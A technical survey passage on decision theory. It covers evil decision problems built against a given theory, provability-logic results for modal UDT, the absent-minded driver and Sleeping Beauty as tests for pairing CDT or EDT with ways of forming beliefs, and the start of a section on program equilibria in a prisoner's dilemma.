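Suppose, for example, that the agent in Newcomb on the past also gets 5,000 for correctly endorsing or denying D. If she holds the laws fixed, raising her hand is worth 954,500 and keeping it down is worth 51,500. If she holds the past fixed, raising it is worth 502,250 and keeping it down is worth 503,750. A contextual theory has to specify which calculation she should use.

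### Changing one's mind before acting

Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, tries to keep both verdicts and the suppositional form. The proof assumes that the agent uses the same probabilities in both problems. Fusco replies that the agent only starts with the same probabilities, because learning what is at stake can change her confidence about what she will do. As she leans towards endorsing D, she becomes more confident that the state of 1900 entailed it. As she leans towards keeping her hand down in Newcomb on the past, she becomes more confident that it did not. By the time she acts, her probabilities in the two problems differ, so no single set of probabilities has to satisfy both inequalities.

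If she faces both problems at once, the payoffs are added together, as in the example with the extra 5,000. Neither option then dominates, and Fusco points out that a two-boxer isn't already committed to either.

This is a valid reply to the proof as Elga states it, but it does not explain how the agent should suppose that she takes the option she is about to reject. Say she is 90% confident in D and has become sure she will endorse it. Endorsing it is the better bet only if supposing that she keeps her hand down makes H less probable, so the supposition must change the past. In Newcomb on the past, if she has become sure she will keep her hand down, doing so is better for every M and T only if supposing that she raises it makes D improbable, so here the supposition must change the laws. Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different, and so gives no reason why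 the answer should change from one problem to the other.

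## Decision problems built so that a given theory does badly

Elga's theorem starts from two particular verdicts. One could instead judge a theory only by its results, and ask that its followers never do worse than followers of a rival theory. Because one can always build a problem that rewards a bad rule, Yudkowsky and Soares limit this aim to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. They suggest that, if fairness can be defined satisfactorily, one theory may match or beat all its rivals in every fair problem. They had not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which functional decision theory (FDT) loses.

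There is, however, a simple recipe for constructing a problem in which any chosen theory loses, and the result looks fair by most definitions.

### A box filled according to a theory

Skalse gives the recipe in its shortest form. Pick any theory X. An agent may take a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. Whoever set up the boxes first worked out what X says about this very problem. They left the opaque box empty if X permits taking it, and put $2,000 in it if X does not. The agent knows all this. Skalse assumes that X always permits at least one option, which leaves three possibilities:

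| X permits | Opaque box contains | A follower of X gets | A rival can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

If X permits only one box, followers of a rival theory that recommends the other box get $1,000 more. If X permits either, followers of a rival that always recommends the transparent box do better than followers of X who take the opaque box, and tie with those who take the transparent one. Skalse answers that amending X to recommend the transparent box in this problem produces a new theory, and that another problem can be built in which the new theory does badly. If X's advice depends on the agent's prior, the contents of the boxes can depend on what X recommends to agents with that prior.

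In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists can say that people who take one box end up richer only because the predictor offered them better options. That reply isn't available here, because everyone has the same two boxes with the same contents. Nobody has to predict the agent's choice either. The problem only requires computing what X recommends, which must be possible if anyone is to use X.

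If X is FDT, the agent reasons that the opaque box would be empty if FDT recommended it. FDT therefore recommends the transparent box, and its followers leave $2,000 in the opaque one. If X is CDT, the recommendation is unclear. Suppose the agent can work out what CDT permits, and therefore what the opaque box contains. If CDT permits taking the opaque box, the box is empty, so CDT should forbid taking it. If CDT forbids taking the opaque box, the box contains $2,000, so CDT should recommend taking it. The same contradiction arises for any theory that satisfies Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent that is certain of the payoffs to take the largest. Such a theory can give a consistent answer only to agents that cannot work out what is in the box.

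### Ten boxes and a simulated agent

*Problematic Problems for TDT*, which the forum writer drnickbone posted in 2012, gives an earlier version aimed at timeless decision theory (TDT), a relative of FDT. Omega offers the two boxes of Newcomb's problem and says that it has already simulated an agent following TDT in this same problem. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took one box, and nothing if it took both. An agent following TDT knows that its choice will match the simulated one, so it takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000. An agent that doesn't follow TDT can work out that the simulated agent took one box, and can safely take both for $1,001,000. If Omega puts nearly $1,000,000 in the transparent box, that agent gets almost twice as much as the one following TDT.

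An agent that expects someone to anticipate its choice can usually protect itself by randomising, as the man in Damascus can with a coin toss that Death cannot predict. Randomising does not protect a follower of TDT in drnickbone's other problem. The agent may take one of ten boxes. Omega has run many simulations of an agent following TDT and put $1,000,000 in the box that such an agent is least likely to take, using the lowest-numbered box if several tie. The smallest of ten probabilities that add up to 1 is at most 1/10, so a follower of TDT has at most a 10% chance of winning. It can reach 10% only by being equally likely to take each box. But then the money is in box 1, and a rival that has followed this reasoning takes box 1 and always wins. With n boxes, the follower's chance is at most 1/n and the rival's is still 100%.

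This result depends on the tie-breaking rule, because nobody could beat 10% if Omega broke ties at random. The rival may also have to calculate the simulated agent's probabilities very precisely, because even a tiny difference between them would put the money in some other box.

Readers of drnickbone's post suggest a way for some TDT agents to avoid losing. Suppose two programs, Alice and Bob, follow TDT and differ only in a code comment that gives the program's name. If Omega shows that it simulated Alice, Bob can tell that he is not the simulated agent and can take both boxes. But drnickbone points out that Alice still loses, and that every variant of TDT will lose in the problem that simulates that variant. Programs that use such small differences to tell themselves apart might also stop cooperating with each other in a prisoner's dilemma. A reader replies that they could still cooperate,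 because Alice and Bob are in symmetrical positions in the dilemma, whereas in Omega's problem Alice's choice affects what is in Bob's boxes and his choice does not affect what is in hers.

### Putting the problems into provability logic

The difficulty with CDT suggests that a problem may not make sense if it depends on a theory's answer to it. Fallenstein, who wrote *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* with Soares, removed this doubt by stating the argument in provability logic.

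Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Numbers can encode computer programs and proofs, so a sentence of arithmetic can state that a certain program outputs 1, or that the axioms prove some other sentence. Provability logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, is the study of what theories of arithmetic can express about their own provability. It adds one symbol, □, to ordinary logic, and □p means that the axioms prove p.

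The box makes some kinds of self-reference safe. No sentence can be true exactly when it is false. But there is a sentence G that is true exactly when the axioms do not prove it:

G ↔ ¬□G

It is equivalent to the statement that the axioms are consistent. *A primer on provability logic* explains that, in general, if a definition mentions the sentence being defined only inside boxes, some sentence satisfies the definition. Such a sentence is a fixed point, and any two fixed points of the same definition are provably equivalent. A computer program can find these fixed points.

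Fallenstein then defines the parts of a decision in this language:

- An agent is a list of sentences, one for each action. The axioms prove that exactly one of them is true, and that one gives the action the agent takes.
- A decision problem is a similar list of outcomes, ranked from best to worst, with blanks for the agent's sentences.
- A decision theory is a list of actions with blanks for the outcomes. All of these blanks are inside boxes.

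The last definition uses boxes because the agent can only look for proofs about the problem. A problem may run the agent's program to determine the agent's action, but if the agent also ran the whole problem, including itself, the calculation would never end. Limiting the agent to proofs also ensures that the rule about fixed points applies, so any theory combined with any problem yields exactly one action and one outcome.

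A problem P is extensional if any two agents a and b that take the same action get the same outcome:

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

A decision problem is provably extensional if provability logic proves this formula. Newcomb's problem is provably extensional if the predictor runs the agent's program and fills the box according to the program's output. The agent's reasons for its choice then make no difference to its payoff.

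Fallenstein's "evil" problem for a theory T takes four steps to build:

1. Let F(a, b) give the best outcome if actions a and b differ, and the second-best outcome if they are the same.
2. Let B be the fixed point of B ↔ T(F(B, B)). It exists because T mentions outcomes only inside boxes, so every B on the right is inside a box too.
3. Define the problem as P(a) = F(a, B). Here B is a particular sentence, which stays the same whoever is choosing.
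4. When a follower of T faces P, its action A must satisfy A ↔ T(P(A)). B satisfies this, because P(B) is F(B, B). Fixed points are unique, so A is equivalent to B, and the follower gets the second-best outcome.

An evil problem for a decision theory gives the second-best outcome to an agent that takes the action the theory recommends, B, and the best outcome to an agent that takes any other action. The outcome depends only on whether the agent's action is B, so the problem is provably extensional. In the simplest example, the theory recommends action 1 in every problem, and its evil problem gives the best outcome for action 2 and the second-best for action 1.

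### How more axioms help

In the same framework, Fallenstein also proved results in favour of an updateless theory. An agent using modal updateless decision theory, or modal UDT, searches for proofs of the form "if I take this action, I get this outcome". It works through the outcomes from best to worst, trying every action for each. It takes the action in the first such statement it can prove, or a default action if it can prove none. Soares and Fallenstein point out a weakness in this approach, since the agent can identify the best policy only if there is a proof that it leads to a good outcome.

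If its axioms prove only truths, modal UDT cannot find a proof that some action leads to the best outcome in its own evil problem. Suppose it found one. It would take that action, B would be the same action, and it would get the second-best outcome, so the axioms would have proved something false.

The remedy is to give the agent more axioms. A provably extensional problem is equivalent to a finite table that lists one outcome for each action, because agents that act alike get the same outcome. The table is a fact of arithmetic, but the agent's original axioms may be too weak to prove it. If a designer adds the table as an axiom, the agent can prove that the best available action leads to the best available outcome, so its search ends no later than that proof. If the search ends earlier, the agent has proved that some action leads to an outcome at least as good. It takes that action and gets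 that outcome, because its axioms are true. In either case, the agent does as well as any agent could.

Christiano suggested a stronger version, which Fallenstein proves in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*. In a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival theory if modal UDT's axioms prove what the rival would do and what outcome it would get. The agent can then prove that copying the rival would bring the same outcome, so it won't accept a worse one. According to a comment below the post, the axioms don't have to be tailored to each problem. One can add a statement that the original axioms are consistent, then a statement that the enlarged set is consistent, and so on, until there are enough to settle the given problem.

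These results are consistent with the existence of evil problems. Every version of modal UDT does badly on some problem, but for every provably extensional problem, some version does as well as possible. Adding an axiom creates a new version that solves the old evil problem but has a new one. A designer who knows the problem in advance can therefore choose sufficient axioms, but someone who can read the finished program can construct a problem on which it does badly.

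The optimality results also depend on what "could have done better" means. *Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes between whether a different agent would have done better and whether the same agent would have done better by choosing differently. The theorem concerns the first question. Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who proved its first version together, chose that question because it seemed easier to analyse, though according to the post, the question about the same agent seems to be what really matters. Evil problems look much less damaging if one asks about the same agent, because if the target theory had recommended another action, that action would have been B, and the theory's followers would still have got the second-best outcome.

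Modal UDT loses its guarantee if the predictor looks for proofs about the agent instead of running its program. Consider an agent that can go left or right. In one problem it gets a prize if and only if the axioms prove that it goes left. In another, it gets a prize if and only if they prove that it goes right. An agent that always goes left wins in one, and an agent that always goes right wins in the other, but no theory in Fallenstein's framework wins in both:

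1. If the axioms were inconsistent, they would prove everything, and every statement inside a box would be true. A theory mentions the problem only inside boxes, so it would then give the same answer in both problems.
2. The axioms can prove step 1. They therefore prove that if the theory gives different answers in the two problems, the axioms are consistent.
3. If the theory won in both problems, the axioms would prove that it goes left in one and right in the other. They would then prove their own consistency.
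4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency. So the theory cannot win in both.

The two wins are incompatible only because the theory has to derive its answers from what it can prove. Similar limits apply to programs that reason about each other by proof. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) shows that if two such programs don't always act alike, some third program will cooperate with one and defect against the other.

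### Calling the problems unfair

The most natural reply is that these problems are unfair. Bentham's Bulldog argues against FDT by imagining a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT, and a commenter answers that one can invent such a world for any theory. That is a good reason to dismiss this example, but it is harder to say what is wrong with Skalse's boxes. Arbital's *Fair problem class* calls a problem fair if payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, not directly on their algorithms. Skalse's problem meets this definition because anyone who takes the opaque box gets the same amount, whatever theory they follow.

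One reader of drnickbone's post suggests also ruling out problems in which an agent lacks information because of the theory it follows rather than because of anything it chooses. In drnickbone's first problem, everyone except a follower of TDT knows that they are not the simulated agent. The further requirement would exclude that problem but keep Newcomb's, where the predictor models whoever is choosing and no theory gives its followers this advantage.

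Another version from the same discussion is harder to exclude. Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a follower of CDT or a follower of TDT, and then fills the opaque box as before. The simulated follower of CDT takes both boxes, so the box contains the million only if Omega simulated TDT. The average payoffs are:

TDT, taking one box: ½ × $1,000,000 = $500,000

CDT, taking both boxes: ½ × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000

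Omega treats the two theories equally, yet followers of CDT win more than followers of TDT. TDT's advice to take one box still seems good for its followers, because they would get only $1,000 if it recommended taking both. That advice raises their average winnings by $499,000 and those of CDT's followers by $500,000. The reader who describes this case concludes that fairness is the wrong label, and that these problems are distinctive because the best result an agent can achieve for itself is not the best that any agent can achieve.

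*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends the restriction to fair problems with a symmetry argument. In Newcomb's Revenge, a predictor simulates each agent in an ordinary Newcomb's problem, which the simulated agent believes is real, and gives $1,000,000 to those that would take both boxes. Followers of CDT get $1,001,000 and followers of FDT get $1,000. But one can just as easily imagine a predictor that rewards taking one box in the ordinary problem, which would reverse the payoffs. If the two cases are equally likely, they cancel out.

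Newcomb's problem does not cancel out in this way. In its mirror image, a predictor pays $1,000,000 to agents she expects to take both boxes in the problem she is actually offering. FDT recommends taking both boxes there, so followers of FDT and CDT both get $1,001,000. FDT therefore keeps the lead it has in the original problem. But the argument assumes that problems designed against each theory are equally common. If many people used one theory, others would have more reason to design problems that exploit it.

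Causal decision theorists need not accept a definition of fairness that favours their opponents. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* holds that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the predictor punishes people for picking the more useful option, and an option's usefulness depends on what it causes. *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* notes a related complaint, that the predictor's forecast depends on an analysis of the agent's algorithm. A definition that excluded every payoff based on such an analysis would rule out Skalse's and drnickbone's problems, but it would also rule out Newcomb's problem, so one-boxers could no longer use their greater wealth as an argument.

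### Different beliefs, different problems

Skalse considers another reply, that followers of X and followers of a rival theory Y face different problems. Both see the same boxes and have the same options, but a follower of X who knows that it follows X concludes that if it takes the opaque box, X must permit doing so and the box must be empty. A follower of Y doesn't draw this conclusion from its own choice.

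Skalse distinguishes three kinds of equivalence between situations. Two situations are physically equivalent if they have the same states, actions, consequences and utilities. They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before choosing, and epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition. The two followers' situations are physically and experientially equivalent but not epistemically equivalent. If theories can be compared only when all three equivalences hold, this case does not show X doing worse than Y in the same problem.

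This requirement would also affect Newcomb's problem. A follower of EDT who knows which theory it follows can predict that it will take one box, and infer that the million is probably there. A follower of CDT can similarly infer that the million is probably not there. Because their beliefs differ, by this standard the greater wealth of one-boxers doesn't show that EDT did better in the same problem. The comparison could meet the standard only if the agents cannot predict their own choices. It would be odd if theories could be compared only when their followers lacked this self-knowledge, and Skalse acknowledges that this consequence may be unwelcome.

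One can also say that X is right to recommend the transparent box even though a rival gets more, because X's followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque box. *Third-person counterfactuals* describes this standard, which compares an agent with itself. In Newcomb's problem, this standard favours taking one box, as the "why ain'cha rich?" argument does. Skalse also sees a difficulty in the boxes case, since a follower of Y who takes the opaque box surely isn't making a mistake, and so what is rational would depend on which theory one already follows. Skalse suspects that making sense of this would amount to saying the two agents face different problems after all.

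### Winning by computing longer

Christiano objects that the rival in an evil problem wins by a computational trick. The rival has to work out what the target theory recommends before responding, so it must think for longer than the target does, and it is no surprise that it does better. A follower of UDT who was told the rival's choice could make the same choice and get the same payoff. On this view the rival has more information but does not reason better, and a good theory need only let its followers do as well as any rival whose choice they have learned.

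Christiano then noticed a case that this weaker standard doesn't cover. Omega tells a UDT agent that a CDT agent takes both boxes, and fills the opaque box according to what a simulated UDT agent does after hearing the same thing. The UDT agent still takes one box, because its choice matches the simulated one. It gets $1,000,000 and the CDT agent gets $1,001,000, even though the UDT agent knew what the CDT agent would do.

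This case does not violate modal UDT's guarantee, which applies only when the axioms prove the rival's outcome as well as its action. If the axioms proved that the rival gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, an agent following modal UDT would conclude that it could get the same by taking both. But then the simulated agent would also take both, the opaque box would be empty, and the proved statement would be false. So if the axioms prove only truths, they cannot prove the rival's outcome.

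Christiano's objection does not affect the usual comparison in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor there models whoever is choosing, however long that agent thinks. A follower of CDT with unlimited computing time would still take both boxes and, if the predictor is right, leave with $1,000.

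## The absent-minded driver and the pairing of beliefs with decision rules

An agent that forgets things can come to disagree with its own earlier plan, even though its aims have not changed and it has learned nothing new. Whether this happens depends on its decision theory and on how it forms beliefs about where it is. Proofs establish which combinations of the two avoid this disagreement.

An agent has imperfect recall if it loses information it once had, including information about its own past choices. The idea is hard to apply to people, who forget unpredictably, but Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that it suits software better. A driving assistant that takes over after a serious mistake has to judge how good the human driver is, but privacy rules may forbid it to store anything about that person.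 A company may run many copies of one program, none of which has information about what the others have done. Developers may also test a program in a simulation that it won't remember when it acts in the real world. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em relied on forgetting unimportant details of earlier play, which left more computing power for the current situation.

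### The driver's plan

The best-known example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

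He cannot plan to take only the second exit, because any instruction he gives himself applies at both junctions. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, but he can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each junction, the plan is worth

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Once he reaches a junction, he may want to change the plan. He always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two times in three, so he might give a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose he now chooses a new p for this junction and any later one. It is worth

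3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

which is highest at p = 1/3. Switching to 1/3 is worth 1.8 and keeping to 2/3 is worth 1.6. Yet he knew all along that he would reach a junction, so arriving at one has told him nothing. If he does switch, his beliefs about where he is change too, and he wants to switch again. The only plan he would keep is p = 4/9, which is worth just 1.19 when judged from the bar.

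Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that different considerations apply when planning and when acting, but that there is no inconsistency. The calculation above does make the odd assumption that the man's new choice carries over to a later junction but not to an earlier one, since it keeps the 3/5 from the old plan. A causal decision theorist would say that his choice now doesn't change what he does at any other junction, while an evidential decision theorist would say that it is evidence about what he does there.

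### Sleeping Beauty

The figure of 3/5 is also open to dispute, and the reasons are clearest in the Sleeping Beauty problem (Elga 2000). Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget Monday, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

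Thirders say Beauty's probability for heads should be 1/3, because only a third of awakenings follow heads in the long run. Halvers say 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew that she would wake. Halvers disagree among themselves about what she should think if someone then tells her it is Monday. David Lewis held that her probability for heads should rise to 2/3, while double halvers keep it at 1/2. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) uses principles that Lewis's followers accept to argue that, if Beauty has been dreaming, the news that someone has woken her today should lower her probability for heads below 1/2.

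Both thirding and double halving extend to any problem with imperfect recall:

- **Generalised thirding** gives each point in the problem a probability proportional to how often the agent can expect to be there, among the points that it cannot tell apart.
- **Generalised double halving** starts with complete histories. It rules out those in which the agent never faces its present situation and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. It then divides each history's probability equally among the points in it where the agent might be.

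For a driver who continues with probability 2/3, the histories are:

| History | Probability | Junctions reached |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the first exit | 1/3 | 1 |
| Takes the second exit | 2/9 | 2 |
| Ends at the motel | 4/9 | 2 |

Thirding gives 3/5 to the first junction. Double halving gives it 1/3 + ½ × (2/9 + 4/9) = 2/3.

### The pairings that work

Suppose the driver is a thirder who follows CDT. He expects to continue with probability 2/3 at any other junction, and considers changing only what he does at this one:

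Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The options are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan he made in the bar.

A double halver who follows EDT also keeps to the plan. Every history includes at least one junction, so reaching one rules out no history, and under EDT a new p applies at both junctions. He therefore values any p at 4p − 3p², as he did in the bar.

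Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best ex ante policy always passes the test set by CDT with generalised thirding. Oesterheld and Conitzer later characterised all the policies that pass it. In the driver's case, continuing is better than exiting by

(4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

for a thirder who follows CDT. The numerator is the slope of 4p − 3p², which is how fast the value of the plan rises as p increases. The denominator is the average number of junctions that he reaches. A tiny change in p affects his choice at both junctions, and for tiny changes the two effects simply add up. CDT with thirding calculates the average effect per junction, so it gives the driver a reason to deviate exactly when a small change of plan would have looked worthwhile in the bar. The same holds in general, and at the best policy no small change is worthwhile.

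The proof for EDT with generalised double halving is shorter. An agent's choice in a situation cannot change the probability of ever reaching that situation, or the histories in which it never arises. The agent therefore ranks its options there as it would have ranked them in advance, with the rest of its policy held fixed.

### What goes wrong with a mismatch

If the driver follows CDT but is a double halver, exiting is worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3 to him and continuing is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3, so he wants to continue more often than he planned. If he follows EDT but is a thirder, he gives double weight to the histories with two junctions. He then values a plan at 2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p), and wants to continue less often. Each driver has exactly one plan that he would keep:

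| Driver | Probability of continuing | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| EDT with double halving | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| CDT with double halving | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| EDT with thirding | 0.528 | 1.275 |

The losses here are small, but a bookmaker can make them certain. Briggs designed a pair of bets against thirders who follow EDT, which *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a forum post from 2024, sets out. With convenient numbers, Beauty can accept a bet on Sunday that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. At each awakening, she can accept another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. The Sunday bet is plainly favourable. When she wakes, she reasons under EDT that if the coin landed tails she will accept the second bet twice, so she values accepting at

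1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12 = $1.67

She takes every bet and loses $2 whichever way the coin lands. A thirder who follows CDT counts only the present $6, so she values the second bet at −$2.33 and declines it. A double halver who follows EDT values it at −$3.50 and also declines it.

Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet that exploits halvers who follow CDT. At each awakening Beauty can accept a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. She gives each outcome a probability of 1/2 and considers only the present bet, so she accepts. Overall, she gains $1.10 on heads and loses $2 on tails, over two awakenings. If she also accepts a Sunday bet that costs $1.50 on heads and pays $1.60 on tails, she is certain to lose 40 cents. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* shows more generally that, among agents who follow CDT, thirders get the highest average payout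 when the payoffs of separate decisions add up, and halvers sometimes do not.

EDT's good pairing depends on an assumption made in its proof, that Beauty's choices in situations that look different are independent. *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer 2015) presents a betting argument that works against EDT whether Beauty is a halver or a thirder, if her choice is evidence of what she would do in situations that look different but are symmetrical. Suppose, for example, that Beauty wakes once in a red room and once in a blue one after tails, but only once, in a room of random colour, after heads. When she finds herself in a red room, even a double halver gives heads a probability of 1/3, because tails guaranteed that she would see red at some point and heads made it only 50% likely. If she also thinks that she would choose the same way in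 a blue room, Briggs's bets cost her $2 again.

### Predictors as copies

Neal uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that CDT can recommend one box in Newcomb's problem, because the agent may be the predictor's simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine how far this reasoning extends. They consider a predictor with 75% accuracy, who might toss a coin, simulate the agent if it lands tails and fill the opaque box at random if it lands heads. The agent faces the choice once after heads and twice after tails, just as Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails. A thirder therefore assigns a probability of 1/3 to being the simulation, and a halfer assigns 1/4.

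With the usual million, both imply that CDT recommends one box. With a prize of $2,500 they disagree. In advance, one box is worth 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875 and both boxes are worth 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625. If the simulation cares what the original receives, the advantage of one box under CDT is

Thirding: 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000 = $167

Halving: 1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000 = −$125

Only the thirder follows the best policy.

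Cooper and colleagues show that suitable beliefs exist for CDT whenever the behaviour of the predictor, or of anyone else whose choice depends on the agent's, varies smoothly with the agent's policy. If that behaviour can jump, then in some cases no reasonable beliefs are suitable.

One of their smooth cases also shows that an agent's having no reason to deviate can mean very little. Dorothea is in a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora chooses twice, each time with no memory of the other choice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, it is as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then with probability 5/6 did what most of them did and otherwise did the opposite. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder in Dorothea's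 position assigns probability 1/7 to being the real one.

Under CDT, she has no reason to depart from any of three policies:

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Ex ante value |
|---|---|
| 0.88 | 2.19 |
| 0 | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | 1.68 |

Cooperating 88% of the time is her best policy, and cooperating 36% of the time is her worst. CDT with thirding allows the worst policy because the slope of her expected payoff is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

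### Policies that pass without being best

Any policy that passes the test of EDT with double halving also passes the test of CDT with thirding, but some policies pass only the second. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the agent chooses L, C or R, possibly twice without remembering the first time, and later chooses X or Y. It gets 5 for playing L, then R, then X; 1 for playing R straight away and then Y; and nothing otherwise.

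| Policy | Value | Passes CDT with thirding | Passes EDT with double halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always C, then X | 0 | yes | no |
| Always R, then Y | 1 | yes | yes |
| L or R with equal chances, then X | 1.25 | yes | yes |

An agent that always plays C cannot reach the 5 by changing a single choice, so CDT gives it no reason to switch. EDT does, because randomising between L and R at every visit would be worth 1.25. But even EDT does not lead an agent away from playing R and then Y, because improving on that policy would require changing its behaviour in two situations it can tell apart, and its choice in one is not evidence about its choice in the other.

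The loss from this can be arbitrarily large. In Tewolde and colleagues' simplest example, an agent goes left or right, forgets which, and chooses again. Going left twice is worth 1, going right twice is worth 2, and going once each way is worth less than 1. An agent that expects to go left on the other occasion should go left on this one, even if going right twice is worth a million.

If all the agent's decision points look the same to it, any policy that passes the EDT test is optimal. The CDT test is also enough in some problems, such as the driver's, where only p = 2/3 passes. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) proves a similar equivalence for a negotiator who does not know how many offers came before.

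### How hard the policies are to find

When an agent remembers everything, a computer can find its best policy efficiently, meaning in a time that grows only as a power of the size of the problem. With imperfect recall this is no longer possible, on standard assumptions about computation. Even deciding whether some policy reaches a given value is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a huge range of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. The policies that pass the two tests are easier to find:

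| Task | With very small errors | With moderately small errors |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether any policy reaches a target value | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find a policy that passes EDT with double halving | PLS-complete | efficient |
| Find a policy that passes CDT with thirding | CLS-complete | efficient |

PLS and CLS are classes of problems that one can solve by making improvements until none is left, though this may take an enormous number of steps. CLS is part of PLS, and computer scientists believe it is strictly smaller. The results for EDT assume a fixed limit on the number of options at each decision. Tewolde and colleagues show that without this limit, no efficient method finds even a moderately accurate solution, under a standard assumption.

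They also show that the policies that pass CDT with thirding are exactly the points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum of the ex ante value. A program can therefore look for such a policy by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting its policy in the direction that raises that value fastest. They ask whether this is a reason to prefer CDT with thirding, at least for some purposes. The easier search is a practical advantage, but it comes from accepting policies that may be far from the best. Deciding whether any passing policy reaches a given value is again NP-hard.

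### Whether beliefs should fit the decision theory

Someone might favour EDT because of Newcomb's problem, favour thirding in Sleeping Beauty because of how often heads awakenings occur, and treat the two questions as unrelated. The two verdicts don't contradict each other on their own. They are linked by the condition that an agent acting on its beliefs should never have a reason to abandon the policy that was best ex ante. Anyone who accepts this condition has to choose a way of forming beliefs and a decision theory together.

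*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* rejects the condition and keeps both verdicts. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, EDT tells her to commit to accepting only the Sunday bet. She can still lose that bet, but a loss is no longer certain. If she can't bind herself, she believes on waking that tails is likely and that her choice is evidence about another awakening, and the post argues that acting on both beliefs is not a mistake. It also argues that adjusting one's beliefs about a coin to suit one's decision theory is bizarre. Someone undecided between CDT and EDT would apparently have to be undecided about the coin for that reason. The right belief would also depend on Beauty's values. A thirder who follows EDT and cares only about money won at the present awakening would value Briggs's second bet at −$2.33 and decline it.

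This is a good objection to using the theorems to prove that the probability of heads is 1/3 or 1/2. A betting loss shows that something is wrong with the combination of a belief and a decision rule, but not which of the two is at fault. An agent that had no chance to commit still takes the loss, though, and a designer who cares about average results has reason to avoid the loss. The designer could also build an updateless agent, which follows the best ex ante policy without consulting any belief about where it is. Whether such an agent is a thirder or a halver doesn't affect what it does, but someone has to find the policy first, which is the NP-hard problem.

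## A prisoner's dilemma between programs that read each other's code

Agents that are exact copies have good reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but few opponents are exact copies. Programs can also establish trust by reading each other's source code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's code, then cooperates or defects once. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

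Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs: each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Someone choosing a program to submit might want it to do four things:

1. cooperate with exact copies of itself;
2. cooperate with differently written programs that would reciprocate;
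3. never cooperate with a program that defects against it, a property known as unexploitability;
4. defect against CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone.

A lookup table doesn't help here because there are infinitely many possible opponents, and their moves can depend on the code of the program they face.

The simplest candidate is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. A standard programming trick lets a program refer to its own code. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and they are in equilibrium because a player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. CliqueBot satisfies the first, third and fourth wishes. It fails the second because adding a comment to one copy, or rewriting it in another language, makes the two versions defect against each other.

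### FairBot and Löb's theorem

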